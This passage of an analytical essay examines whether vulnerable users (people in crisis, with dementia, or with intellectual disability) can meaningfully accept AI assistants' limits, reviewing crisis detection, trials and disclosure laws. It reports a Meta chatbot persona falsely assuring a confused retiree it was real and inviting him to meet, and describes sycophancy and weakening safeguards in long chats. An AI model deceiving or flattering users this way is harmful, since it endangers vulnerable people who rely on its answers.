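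A user's capacity to consent in March is poor evidence of her capacity in July. Marcó-García and colleagues cite a study of 160 patients in which the share lacking capacity fell from 24.3 percent at admission to 5.4 percent at follow-up. If that many patients can regain capacity during treatment, other people can lose it between signing up for a service and using it.

In a medical advance directive, a person who has capacity records which treatment she would want or refuse if she later lost it. Okai and colleagues note that such directives have legal weight under mental capacity legislation. A provider could argue that the woman's click deserves similar respect, since she made an informed choice when she was well, and ignoring it because of her illness seems to deny her earlier self a say.

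The analogy fails mainly because a person writing a directive considers what may happen when she is ill and decides what others should do then. In March the woman was thinking about recipes and emails, and the notice did not prompt her to imagine using the assistant while manic. Her click also gives other people no instructions for her care, as a directive would, and mainly protects the company.

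The risk she accepted has also changed. The warning "This assistant can be wrong" describes a modest danger to someone who can notice a bad answer and ignore it. She could do that in March but may not be able to in July, when an assistant that praises her business plan could lead her to lose her savings. The warning is the same, but she never agreed to rely on the assistant without her own judgement as a safeguard.

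An earlier choice could serve as a directive if it dealt with the illness specifically. For example, she could tell the assistant in March not to encourage large purchases if she seems manic, and to suggest that she phone her sister. It would still be unclear what should happen if she cancels the instruction in July. If the provider always obeys her latest message, the instruction is useless when she needs it, but if the provider refuses to let her cancel, it may hold her to an old decision when she is well. A reasonable compromise would be a short delay before a cancellation takes effect, with a notice to her sister if she agreed to that in advance.

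### What OpenAI's estimates count

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.15 percent of active users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07 percent show possible signs of a mental-health emergency related to psychosis or mania. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts these shares to 1.2 million and 560,000 people, based on 800 million weekly users. The two groups overlap, so adding the figures would count some people twice.

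To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides (which it calls "taxonomies") to the properties of sensitive conversations. It reviewed its definitions with outside mental-health experts and used them to measure real ChatGPT traffic. It calls the results an initial analysis that may change materially, and warns that future measurements may not be comparable. A lower figure next year might therefore reflect a new definition rather than fewer people in crisis.

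False positives could inflate the estimates considerably. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some to find a useful share of the real cases, but in the post it doesn't give an error rate or say whether it corrected the estimates for errors. If it didn't, and the system wrongly flags just one in every thousand users without suicidal intent, about 800,000 of the 1.2 million would be false positives. The system probably also misses real cases. Teismann and colleagues report that 50 to 60 percent of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour do not disclose them to others, although some may be more open with a chatbot.

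To check the estimates, outsiders would need the conversations, which OpenAI cannot publish without exposing the people who wrote them. OpenAI reports in the post that clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time, but they were judging whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable, not whether users were in crisis. An independent auditor with confidential access could classify a sample of conversations and compare the results with OpenAI's.

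The figures also measure signs of a crisis rather than lack of capacity. The hospital research suggests that many of the 1.2 million could still make some decisions. But even if two-thirds were false positives, several hundred thousand people a week would be using ChatGPT in a state that gives a provider good reason to doubt their earlier acceptance.

### Responding once signs appear

When a user shows signs of a crisis, the provider should first stop treating the earlier acceptance as sufficient. That means the assistant answers as if the user had accepted no risk of error. For instance, it would decline to tell the manic woman that she can stop her medication, and would help her reach the doctor who prescribed it. This doesn't require a finding of incapacity, which nobody could responsibly make from a chat. One calm message shouldn't restore the earlier acceptance, because a person's mental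 state can fluctuate during a crisis.

Some providers also change which model answers. In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models, which it said applied safety guidelines more consistently (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025). A month later, OpenAI said that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91 percent of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 percent for the previous version. On psychosis, mania and similar problems, the score rose from 27 to 92 percent.

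OpenAI chose the tests, defined good behaviour and scored the answers automatically, so the improvement is OpenAI's own claim. Because it also picked cases likely to go wrong, the failure rates don't describe ordinary use. But the jump from 27 to 92 percent shows how much the risk to psychotic users can depend on which version they use. Someone who accepted the notice that summer could not have known which version she would be using when she fell ill.

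Better answers do not replace human help. The assistant should give the number of a crisis line that works where the user is, and tell him to call emergency services if he is in immediate danger. It should do this in a few short sentences. Marcó-García and colleagues describe research in which about 25 percent of patients could not express a choice between treatments. The share was 37.5 percent when researchers gave patients more information.

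A user can also choose in advance who should hear about a crisis. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult name one other adult, who has a week to accept. If software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a brief message that mentions self-harm and suggests checking in, but includes none of the conversation.

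Choosing someone in advance to be alerted in a crisis is much closer to an advance directive than clicking to agree at sign-up is. The user makes the decision while well, for a specific kind of crisis, and picks who receives the alert. Because the user picked that person, the alert is easier to justify than one sent to a teenager's parent, who may be the source of the danger. It also avoids most of the dispute over capacity, because the user has already agreed to it.

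ChatGPT's trusted contact feature covers only people who set it up, and someone with nobody to name cannot use it. According to heise online's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises*, it works only on personal accounts, so an employee who confides in ChatGPT through a work account is not covered. The alerts concern self-harm, so a manic woman could spend her savings without her sister being alerted. Users can also remove their contact at any time, including during a crisis.

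An assistant should keep talking to a user in crisis. Teismann and colleagues report that many suicidal patients want to discuss their thoughts with someone in detail. In an initial study they cite, inviting patients to tell the story of their crisis reduced suicidal thoughts more than a standard risk assessment did. Trained clinicians held those conversations, so the finding doesn't show that a chatbot should do the same. But it is a good reason not to just give the user a phone number and end the conversation. The assistant can refuse dangerous requests and still listen, help the user write a message to a friend, or stay with them while they wait for someone to answer the phone.

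### False alarms and users who stop confiding

False alarms are an even bigger problem here than in age prediction, because users showing signs of a crisis are much rarer than minors. A hypothetical service has a million weekly users, of whom 0.15 percent, or 1,500, write about suicidal plans. Its software detects 1,350 of them, or 90 percent. If it also wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else, that adds 9,985 people, and 88 percent of the alarms are false. Wrongly flagging only 0.1 percent would reduce the false alarms to about 1,000, which is still 43 percent of all alarms.

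Predicting who will die by suicide is harder still. Teismann and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 37 studies in which about 95 percent of the psychiatric patients classed as high-risk did not die by suicide during an average of more than five years. Of all the patients who did die by suicide, 44 percent had not been classed as high-risk. Predictions also get worse over shorter periods, because fewer deaths occur in them. In a calculation for patients just discharged from hospital, there were about 77 false positives for each correct prediction over a year and about 4,600 over a day.

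A provider should therefore respond to what the user has written rather than to a prediction of risk. Teismann and colleagues discuss such a precautionary approach, in which a plausible and serious threat justifies action even though nobody can quantify it. They also quote the English guideline on self-harm, which warns against using low, medium and high risk categories to decide who gets treatment. For an assistant, this means offering the crisis line to anyone who mentions suicidal thoughts, including users the software rates as low-risk.

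How certain the provider needs to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Showing a helpline number to a novelist who is writing a sad scene irritates her for a moment. Telling her brother that she may be in danger frightens him and reveals something about her private life, so a trained person should review the conversation first, as OpenAI's procedure requires. OpenAI concedes that even a reviewed notification may not reflect exactly what the user is experiencing. Calling emergency services to her home could do much more harm, so it should require signs of immediate danger.

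Intrusive responses can drive adults away, as they can teenagers who fear that a parent will find out. Teismann and colleagues report that many suicidal people already hide their thoughts, though this doesn't show that alerts are the reason. Explaining the alerts in advance should help, as with linked accounts. A provider could also count how many users leave a conversation right after a crisis message, and test whether different wording keeps more of them talking.

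## Judging consent in users with dementia or other cognitive impairment

The law in England and Wales starts by assuming that people with dementia can consent, as do many researchers who invite them to join studies. A cautious provider might instead treat them all as unable to accept an assistant's notice, because dementia usually gets worse. A user who forgets the notice may forget every reminder too, and may eventually be unable to understand it at all, whereas a person who recovers from a manic episode can reread it and understand it as well as before.

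### Presuming capacity, then supporting it

The Mental Capacity Act requires everyone to presume that a person has the capacity to decide until someone establishes that he lacks it. The interview study *What needs to be addressed in caring for people living with dementia?* quotes this rule from section 1(2). The Act also forbids treating him as unable to decide merely because his decision is unwise, or before all practicable steps to help him have failed. So if a man with dementia can't follow a notice in small grey print, no one can conclude that he lacks capacity without first trying a clearer one.

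Dementia research offers examples of practicable steps. In *A feasibility randomised controlled trial of Empowered Conversations*, which tested communication training for family carers, researchers used easy-to-read materials, explained the study in several ways, and chose a time and place that suited the person with dementia. *An intervention to provide nutritional care for people living with dementia*, a trial protocol, also uses a one-page leaflet with pictures. If the Empowered Conversations researchers still thought someone lacked capacity, they discussed this with the person and the carer, then approached a personal consultee, usually a relative or friend. The consultee has a limited role, which in the nutritional care protocol is to tell researchers what the person would want.

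Researchers don't always presume capacity as firmly as the Act does. The researchers who quoted section 1(2) also asked carers to confirm that participants had capacity, and screened anyone who came without a carer by talking to them first. This is understandable, because they wanted to recruit only people who could consent, but it comes close to testing people because of their diagnosis.

The legal presumption that a person is capable exists to protect his right to make his own decisions, and is not evidence that he understood a particular notice. An AI provider might argue that the law obliges it to presume its users capable, so it may rely on their acceptance. But it is in a poor position to invoke the Act if it has done nothing to help them understand the notice.

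### Best interests against will and preferences

If a person cannot make a decision even with support, the Act lets others make it in the person's best interests. They must consider the person's past and present wishes, feelings and values, but can overrule them.

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, by contrast, recognises that people with disabilities have legal capacity (the power to hold rights and make legally effective decisions) on an equal basis with others. It also obliges states to give them access to the support they need to exercise that capacity. In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the convention concluded that states must replace decisions made on someone's behalf with supported decision-making, in which others help the person reach and communicate their own decision. If significant efforts fail to establish what the person wants, those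 providing support should follow the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences, even if they think something else would be better for the person. The committee objects to capacity tests because states apply them mainly to disabled people and then deny a basic right to those who fail.

Critics reply that some people can't form a decision however much support they get. Someone else then has to decide for them, and calling that decision an interpretation of the person's will may only hide who made it. The committee's approach is also hard to apply when a person's present wishes conflict with those he held for most of his life.

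Relatives can easily guess wrong, though, because people with the same diagnosis want different things. In *Implications of Public Disclosure of Personal Information in a Mobile Alert App*, Adekoya, Daum and colleagues (2025) interviewed three people with dementia about an app that publishes the details of someone who has gone missing. One thought privacy should not matter in that situation. Another, who had once been lost, asked what would happen if the person just wanted to be alone for a few days.

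The two approaches differ most over harmless habits in using an AI assistant. Suppose a widower with dementia enjoys chatting to his assistant in the evening, and his daughter finds this humiliating. A best-interests decision could allow her to remove it after weighing his wishes. Under the convention, she would have to start from the fact that he likes it and ask how to make it safer. Both approaches would probably lead to the same decision about medicines, since a man who was always careful with his tablets would not want to follow a machine's guess.

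The convention's approach suits a provider better because a provider has no authority to make decisions for its users. The provider can offer support, and a cautious answer does not take away anyone's right to decide.

### Explaining the notice, and explaining it again

Suppose the widower is 78, has early Alzheimer's disease and lives alone. His daughter puts a voice assistant in his kitchen. The standard notice puts three ideas in one sentence, so she replaces it with a card beside the device that uses short sentences: "This is a computer. It makes mistakes. Ring me about your tablets."

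She then asks him to explain the card in his own words. Adekoya and colleagues used this method, called teach-back, with their participants who had dementia, asking an open question to check that they understood the procedure, the risks and how to withdraw. Professionals had already identified these three participants as able to consent, so the study shows that the method is workable in mild dementia but not how often it gives the right result. A practical question from the daughter would be better still, such as what he would do if the computer told him to take another tablet, because he can't answer it by politely agreeing.

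Suppose a man with dementia correctly explains on Tuesday morning what the assistant is and agrees to rely on it. On Wednesday afternoon he asks it whether he has taken his morning tablet, believing that he is talking to a nurse at the surgery. Nobody made a mistake on Tuesday. Under the Mental Capacity Act, a person can be able to make a decision even if they retain the relevant information only briefly. That makes sense for a single decision made while the person remembers the facts. But this man decides again whether to rely on the assistant every time he hears an answer, so his agreement on Tuesday covers Wednesday's answer only if he still remembers what the assistant is.

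Consent in dementia has to be continuing consent, which people check again as the person's memory and wishes change. *The Importance of a Relationship-Centred Approach to Deprescribing for People with Dementia*, a study about reducing medicines, considered capacity on the telephone, at the consent visit and again just before the interview. Its interviews with patients lasted 30 minutes on average, whereas an AI assistant may stay in someone's kitchen for years after being explained to them once.

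The best time to repeat the notice is when it matters, so if the man asks about tablets, the assistant can tell him in the same reply that it is a computer and doesn't know what he has taken. However, Amabili, Maranesi and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Dashboard for Managing an Ecosystem and People With Dementia* that people start losing the ability to understand social robots and interactive games between early and middle dementia. Once he can't remember the explanation for the length of one answer, another reminder cannot make his acceptance valid.

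He can still refuse the assistant. If he unplugs it, shouts at it or becomes upset when it speaks, his daughter should find out why and switch it off if he wants it gone. The Act similarly bars researchers from continuing with anything a participant without capacity appears to object to, unless they are doing it to protect the participant from harm or relieve pain. But if he doesn't object to the assistant, that doesn't mean he accepts it, since he may be content because he thinks a nurse is looking after him.

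A representative should make only the decisions that a person with dementia can't. In *Protocol of a dyadic, app-supported collaborative care intervention trial for informal caregivers*, a German study, people with dementia receive a simplified consent form, and researchers turn to a legal representative only if the person cannot consent. A widower with dementia who can choose his own music and decide whether to talk about football may still need someone else to decide whether an AI assistant should have access to his bank account. In England and Wales, his daughter can make binding decisions for him only if she has a lasting power of attorney or a court's authority. Even then, like a parent who approves a child's account, she won't be there to judge the answers the assistant gives him.

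### What the trials tested

*Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia* (Chan, Ng and Liu, 2026) reviewed 40 studies of chatbots and talking robots for people with dementia, people with mild cognitive impairment, and their carers. Only eight studies were randomised, and 26 had fewer than 30 participants. Twenty-four tested robots, and only eight used large language models or similar generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude.

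| System (studies reviewed by Chan and colleagues) | Design and participants | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| PIO, a social robot | Randomised; 66 people with mild to moderate dementia | Gain of 3.9 points on a 30-point cognitive test; no significant difference in depression |
| NAO, a robot giving memory training | Randomised; 52 people with Alzheimer's disease living in institutions | No cognitive advantage over usual care, but more smiling and laughing |
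| Kabochan, a companion robot | Randomised; 103 residents with dementia | Less distress among caregivers at week 16 |
| CLOVA CareCall, a telephone service | Quasi-experimental; 80 people with dementia | Lower depression scores and better memory; no change in attention or language |
| Kiera, a virtual companion using GPT-3.5 | Feasibility study; 10 residents in long-term care | Six of the ten were willing to talk to it again |
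| PDC30, an automated programme for carers | Randomised; 274 carers in 43 countries | Small improvements in carers' depression and burden after one month |

The largest trial involved carers, so it doesn't show whether a person with dementia can use an assistant safely. Some results for people with dementia are encouraging, but Chan and colleagues found that no outcome in any randomised trial had a low overall risk of bias. No adequately powered randomised trial has yet compared a system based on a large language model with usual care.

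In their review, Chan and colleagues report that conversations became 18 times longer when Kiera's developers replaced scripted replies with GPT-3.5, but this figure is doubtful. According to their own summary of the study, sessions averaged 2 minutes 48 seconds before the change and lasted "up to" 53 minutes 50 seconds after it. If the second figure is a maximum, the average rose by less than reported. Chan and colleagues also caution that longer conversations are a sign of engagement and don't prove any benefit.

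Long conversations don't prove understanding either. In a Japanese nursing home, residents' conversations with two small robots lasted almost 13 minutes on average, even though the robots' speech recognition made about 78 errors for every 100 words spoken. Not all of these residents had dementia. If people keep talking to a machine that gets most of their words wrong, a provider can't treat continued use as a sign that they know its limits.

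Chan and colleagues report that researchers routinely obtained consent from surrogates. Surrogate consent may be acceptable for a supervised study, where an ethics committee has considered the risks and somebody can stop a session. But it doesn't show whether the participants themselves could accept the risk of a wrong answer.

### From the day room to a kitchen at night

Supervised trials avoid much of the risk that users face at home. *Let's make up a story* tested a storytelling robot in an open room at an assisted living and memory-care facility, where other residents could come and watch. The study excluded people with severe dementia, who had limited ability to interact with the robot. Staff could have stepped in if the robot had confused someone.

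Many of the machines also do much less than a general assistant. Amabili and colleagues describe Tessa, a small robot that speaks reminders written by a carer and understands yes-or-no answers. Tessa can deliver a reminder at the wrong moment, but it doesn't make up advice about medicines. It was one of six devices tested together in a project. The project's second round involved 26 people with dementia and had no control group. Preliminary results suggested that the system partly relieved carers' stress, and that the quality of life of people with dementia did not worsen.

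A few studies took place in people's homes. In Korea, 46 people with mild cognitive impairment took part in a four-week trial, and those who had a robot at home improved more in working memory than the control group. In Japan, five older women with mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis tried a companion robot. Their psychological scores didn't improve consistently, though four wanted to keep the robot.

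These home studies come closest to the widower's situation. Chan and colleagues looked for effects on cognition, wellbeing, carers and ease of use. They did not measure whether participants remembered that the system was a machine or acted on false information it gave them. The research suggests that many people with mild or moderate dementia can enjoy a talking machine when others are nearby, but it gives almost no support for letting them depend on one when they are alone.

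Taking an assistant away could also do harm. When researchers removed the Kabochan robot, residents' neuropsychiatric symptoms became more severe. A relative or provider who withdraws an assistant because the user can no longer accept its limits should expect the user to miss it and should arrange other companionship.

### Intellectual disability and autism

The studies in Chan and colleagues' review weren't about intellectual disability or autism, and there is little direct evidence on how well people in either group understand an assistant's limits. Internet Matters gives a figure for vulnerable children who had no concerns about following a chatbot's advice, but it combines children with special educational needs and those with health conditions, so it can't be applied to autistic children in particular.

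An adult with an intellectual disability may need a simpler explanation than the widower but remember it for much longer. If a support worker shows her two or three wrong answers about places she knows, she may remember for years that the assistant makes mistakes. Some people with intellectual disabilities tend to say yes to questions they haven't understood, so asking them "Do you understand?" is especially unreliable.

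Many autistic adults will fully understand the notice. Some may take its language more literally than the writer intended, which is a reason to state exactly what the assistant can't do. A provider can't infer much about consent from robots built for autistic children. *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots* (Tamir, 2025) mentions Milo, a robot that makes facial expressions to help these children identify emotions, but a child can learn from its face without relying on it for advice.

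### Whether comfort can justify deception

The assistant's manner encourages the widower's false belief that it is a nurse. Tamir argues that robots designed to seem human deceive people in this way, since users may come to believe that the machine understands them and returns their affection. Such deception can undermine users' autonomy by depriving them of the truth they need when choosing whether a machine should care for them, and it can lead them away from the kind of life they want. Some philosophers Tamir discusses, notably Sparrow and Sparrow, think the intention to deceive is wrong even when it is kind, because illusions don't serve a person's real interests.

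Kreitmair (2025), in *The Fundamental Fallacy of “Empathic AI”*, argues that patients reasonably expect a clinician to recognise them as people whose reasons matter, and that a chatbot can only imitate this recognition because it has to be freely given, conscious and mutual. Kreitmair describes a demonstration in which a company's telephone agent introduces itself to a patient as an "AI chronic care manager" and soon afterwards says it is relieved he is back home. A listener with dementia may have forgotten the introduction and remember only that someone was relieved, whereas a healthy listener can treat the remark as mere politeness.

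The case for allowing some deception rests on comfort and independence. Tamir points out that a machine can answer the same question repeatedly without the irritation a tired carer might show, and may help people stay in their own homes for longer, which many want. On this view, independence at home is also part of autonomy. Consequentialists accept benign deception if it leads to good outcomes and does not betray the person's trust. Correcting a false belief can also be cruel, because a man with memory loss might discover every afternoon that his companion isn't a person, and be hurt each time.

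These benefits justify less deception than they first seem to. A machine can be patient and give reminders without pretending to be human. The evidence of comfort is also mixed. The telephone service lowered depression scores, but the PIO robot did not significantly lower them, and few studies measured loneliness. Tamir proposes permitting only the minimum deception that care requires.

As a reasonable minimum, an assistant could let a pleasant conversation continue without constantly announcing that it is software, but it should never claim to be a person and should answer truthfully and gently if the user asks. Someone in early dementia could also record how often he would want to be corrected later. This record would be a better guide to his wishes than a relative's guess, but it wouldn't excuse a false claim that puts him in danger.

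### A Meta persona that claimed to be real

Horwitz (2025) reported for Reuters on a persona that made that claim, in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey, had a stroke in 2017, and his family said he never regained the concentration to cook. By early 2025 he had bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away.

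On Facebook Messenger he began exchanging messages with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona created by Meta. The screen gave him conflicting information about what it was:

- A line at the top stated that AI generated the messages and that some might be inaccurate or inappropriate. The persona's first few replies pushed it off the screen.
- The letters "AI" appeared under the persona's name in smaller type.
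- A blue check mark appeared beside its picture. Meta says this mark signals that a profile is authentic.

He told the persona, in often garbled messages, that he had had a stroke and was confused. It flirted with him, proposed meeting in person, and gave him an address and a door code. He asked repeatedly whether it was real, and it assured him it was.

On March 25, 2025, he packed a suitcase to visit it in New York. His wife and daughter tried to talk him out of going, his wife hid his phone, and the family called the police, who said they couldn't stop him from leaving. He fell on his way to the train, injuring his head and neck, and died three days later. Meta declined to comment on his death or to explain why it let chatbots tell users they were real. An internal policy document seen by Reuters didn't restrict such claims. Four months after his death, the company's personas were still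 making similar claims to a Reuters reporter.

Horwitz describes no assessment of Wongbandue's capacity, but Wongbandue's acceptance of the label wasn't valid even if he had capacity. He doubted that Billie was real and asked whether she was, and the product gave him a false answer. Even a person with a perfect memory can't validly accept a limit that the product denies. Wongbandue's impairment probably mattered more to what happened next, since a healthier man might have noticed the small letters or listened to his wife.

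More frequent labels might not have saved him. Horwitz mentions a New York law that requires a disclosure at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours, but the entire exchange was only about a thousand words long. An age check would not have helped either, because he was an adult. In Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta’s AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), Robert Mahari of Stanford University worries that lawmakers will focus on age checks for children and neglect vulnerable adults, a group that could include anyone who is lonely.

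### What the European ban requires someone to prove

The European Union's AI Act contains a ban that could apply to a similar case in Europe. Article 5(1)(b), which has applied since February 2, 2025, prohibits AI systems that exploit certain vulnerabilities. To establish a breach, an authority has to show several things together:

1. A company placed the system on the market or put it into service, or someone used it.
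2. The person or group was vulnerable because of age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.
3. The system exploited that vulnerability.
4. Its objective or effect was to materially distort the person's behaviour.
5. The distortion caused significant harm to that person or someone else, or was reasonably likely to.

The authority does not have to prove that the company intended harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The article makes no exception for users who accepted a notice, so clicking "I agree" would not make an exploitative system lawful.

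With a persona like Billie, an authority could fairly easily show distorted behaviour, because the invitation led a confused man to set out for a city at night to meet someone who didn't exist. The company might argue that his fall was an accident too remote from the conversation. Exploitation would probably be the hardest element to prove, because a company whose persona flirts with everyone can say it took no advantage of one man's impairment. The authority's best reply would be that the persona kept inviting him after he disclosed his stroke and confusion. Loneliness isn't on the article's list, so a lonely but healthy forty-year-old would have a weaker case, even if the same invitation deceived her.

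The ban does little to protect the widower with the tablets, because an unintentional error isn't exploitation. If his assistant wrongly tells him that he hasn't taken his morning dose and he takes it twice, he may be seriously harmed. To be protected, he needs an assistant that doesn't guess and someone to make sure he can check its answer elsewhere, for example in a pill box with a compartment for each day.

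## Writing and testing a disclosure

The forty-year-old woman and the three children read a notice that said, "This assistant can be wrong, is not a person and cannot get help for you". It is more informative than many real notices, but it omits two limits that matter a great deal to vulnerable users. Assistants tend to agree with whoever is using them, and their safeguards can weaken during a long conversation. Users can't accept limits they have never heard of, so a provider that wants to rely on their acceptance must first make sure its disclosure includes those limits.

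### Five limits a user needs to know

Users need to know both the first limit, that the assistant is not a person, and what follows from it. For example, nobody will wonder how they are doing if they stop typing.

A warning about mistakes should describe the kinds that occur. Koliou and colleagues list factual errors, omissions, inconsistent framing and false reassurance, and add that the same system may answer differently when someone repeats or rephrases a question. False reassurance is the main danger for a girl who hopes her rash can wait until morning. Users also need to know roughly how often the assistant is wrong. Koliou and colleagues want surgeons to present risks as absolute frequencies. A provider could do the same, for example by stating how many of 100 test questions about medicines its assistant got wrong, and would have to update the figure with every release.

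A disclosure should warn separately that assistants tend to agree with their users. Tappin's *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* quotes a study in *Science* which found that chatbots available in mid-2025 affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. In several experiments, participants discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot, which was sycophantic for half of them. The study concluded that sycophancy left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Newer models may flatter less, but a warning about mistakes still doesn't cover this danger, because a manic woman whose assistant praises her business plan is unlikely to see the praise as a mistake.

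A notice about emergencies has to match what the product does. In August 2025, OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police because it wanted to protect users' privacy. It has since added alerts to parents and trusted contacts, but only for people who set them up. A user who wrongly believes that someone is monitoring the conversation and will send help may wait instead of calling for help.

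### Safeguards in long conversations

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards are more reliable in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT correctly suggests a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but after many messages over a long period it gives an answer that violates the safeguards. People who are lonely or distressed probably have many of these long conversations, and they are also the users whose acceptance is most often in doubt.

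In October 2025, OpenAI claimed that an updated GPT-5 was over 95 percent reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50 percent in internal tests, but it gives no starting rate. A 95 percent rate can't rise by half, so the later tests probably used harder cases.

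When a user starts a new conversation, ChatGPT can now also use short notes about warning signs from earlier ones. OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time. It still calls the problem a long-term challenge. Its work so far concerns self-harm and harm to others, so it provides no evidence that advice about medicines or money stays equally careful after 200 messages.

Advice about this limit is hard to write. A user who is told to start a new chat may lose the context that would have prompted the assistant to be careful. Advising a distressed user to talk to a person as well is safer. The provider also has to keep repairing the weakness, since users can do little about it.

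### A draft, and what current notices leave out

A disclosure that covers all five limits could read:

- "This is a computer program. No person checks its replies before you see them."
- "It can give a wrong answer that sounds right. Ask a pharmacist or doctor before you act on advice about medicines."
- "It often agrees with people. That does not mean you are right."
- "Its safety rules can work less well in a long chat. If you are upset, talk to a person too."
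- "It will not call an ambulance. In an emergency, phone for help yourself."

The table compares this draft with three notices that providers have used. The first is "ChatGPT can make mistakes", which is probably not enough to protect users who see the program as human-like, according to a post from the Uehiro Oxford Institute. TechCrunch's *California becomes first state to regulate AI companion chatbots* reports that Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, describes its chats as AI-generated and fictionalized. The third is the line above Meta's "Big sis Billie" persona in 2025.

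| Limit | ChatGPT | Character.AI | Meta's persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a person | No | Yes | Yes, until it scrolled off the screen |
| How it errs | Only that it can | Only that the chats are fiction | Only that some messages may be inaccurate or inappropriate |
| Tends to agree | No | No | No |
| Safeguards can weaken | No | No | No |
| What it can't do in an emergency | No | No | No |

Providers may explain more in their help pages, as OpenAI did about long conversations, but a frightened user is unlikely to look there first.

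The draft is also much longer than a single line, and many people would skip it. A provider could show all five statements once and then repeat each one when it applies. For example, it could repeat the statement about agreement when a user asks who was right in a quarrel.

Shortening a text can also remove meaning. Koliou and colleagues describe a Korean study in which a language model edited information about liver surgery. The sentences became shorter and two readability measures improved, but reviewers rated the descriptions of risk lower. A provider that shortens "a wrong answer that sounds right" to "mistakes" makes the notice easier to read but removes the warning that wrong answers can sound right. Changing the format may help more. Goldschmitt and colleagues cite research in which patients understood spoken explanations better than written consent forms, and note that hospitals have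 made videos particularly for patients with cognitive or sensory impairments.

### The notices that New York and California require

New York's Article 47, in effect since November 2025, covers AI companions, which The Indian Express describes as systems designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). A general assistant with a memory could fit that definition. A kitchen speaker like the widower's is exempt only if it neither sustains a relationship nor produces replies likely to stir his emotions.

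In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law (SB 1119), which replaces SB 243's duties towards known minors with new ones. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text.

| | New York, Article 47 | California, SB 243 | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must receive a notice | Every user of an AI companion | Any user, if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it is human; every user the operator knows is a minor | Every child user |
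| When | At the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours if it continues | No set time for the general notice; for known minors, a reminder at least every three hours | Periodically during extended interactions |
| Content | The user is not communicating with a human | The chatbot is artificially generated and not human; the reminder also tells minors to take a break | The child is interacting with AI |
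| Form | Clear and conspicuous, spoken or written | Clear and conspicuous | Language and format appropriate to a child |

SB 243 also requires operators to disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. Both states require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. In California, the protocol must include a referral to a crisis service. This referral is more useful than a general emergency notice because it appears when the user needs it.

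The required notices deal almost entirely with the first of the five limits. Neither Article 47 nor SB 243 requires a company to tell users that the chatbot makes mistakes, tends to agree with them or may become less safe in a long conversation. New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) sets no exact wording or type size for the notice. Its timing also suits long sessions better than frequent short ones. Someone who talks to an AI companion for 40 minutes six times a day may see the notice only once.

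California's "reasonable person" test may not protect cognitively impaired adults well. Suppose a chatbot has a small label that most people notice. A man with dementia may miss it and believe he is talking to a nurse, but the company can argue that no reasonable person would make that mistake, so it doesn't have to give him notice. New York's rule avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on who is likely to be misled.

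The change to Adam's Law may leave a gap for children. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of its duties start on July 1, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. On a plain reading of those dates, California will require no periodic AI reminders for known minors in the six months between. Many developers will first receive age signals and learn which users are minors during those same months.

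Enforcement differs too. Only the Attorney General can enforce New York's law, and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. Under SB 243, a person injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

### Understanding, trust and reliance

A notice can change what users know, how much they trust the assistant, and what they do with its answers. A change in one doesn't necessarily bring the expected change in the others. Drivers know that a navigation system isn't a person and still follow it down the wrong street. A teenager may even trust a chatbot more because it is a machine with no reason to gossip or take sides.

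*The Transparency Trap* summarises earlier research in which disclaimers worked only if people noticed them, understood them and saw them as relevant to their decision. Repeating the same warning under every reply can cause warning fatigue, and users come to treat it as background text. The paper also suggests that users who correctly understand "this may be inaccurate or incomplete" may trust the assistant more, because they take the warning as a sign of honesty.

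The evidence is strongest on whether disclosures improve understanding, but it comes from medical consent. Koliou and colleagues report a review in which 11 of 13 interactive digital tools improved patients' comprehension, as did all three spoken methods that tested patients or asked them to explain the information back. A review of surgical research found better early comprehension in 21 of 30 studies. Effects on what patients remembered later were less consistent. Even if patients remember enough on the morning of an operation, users of AI assistants may need to remember a notice for months.

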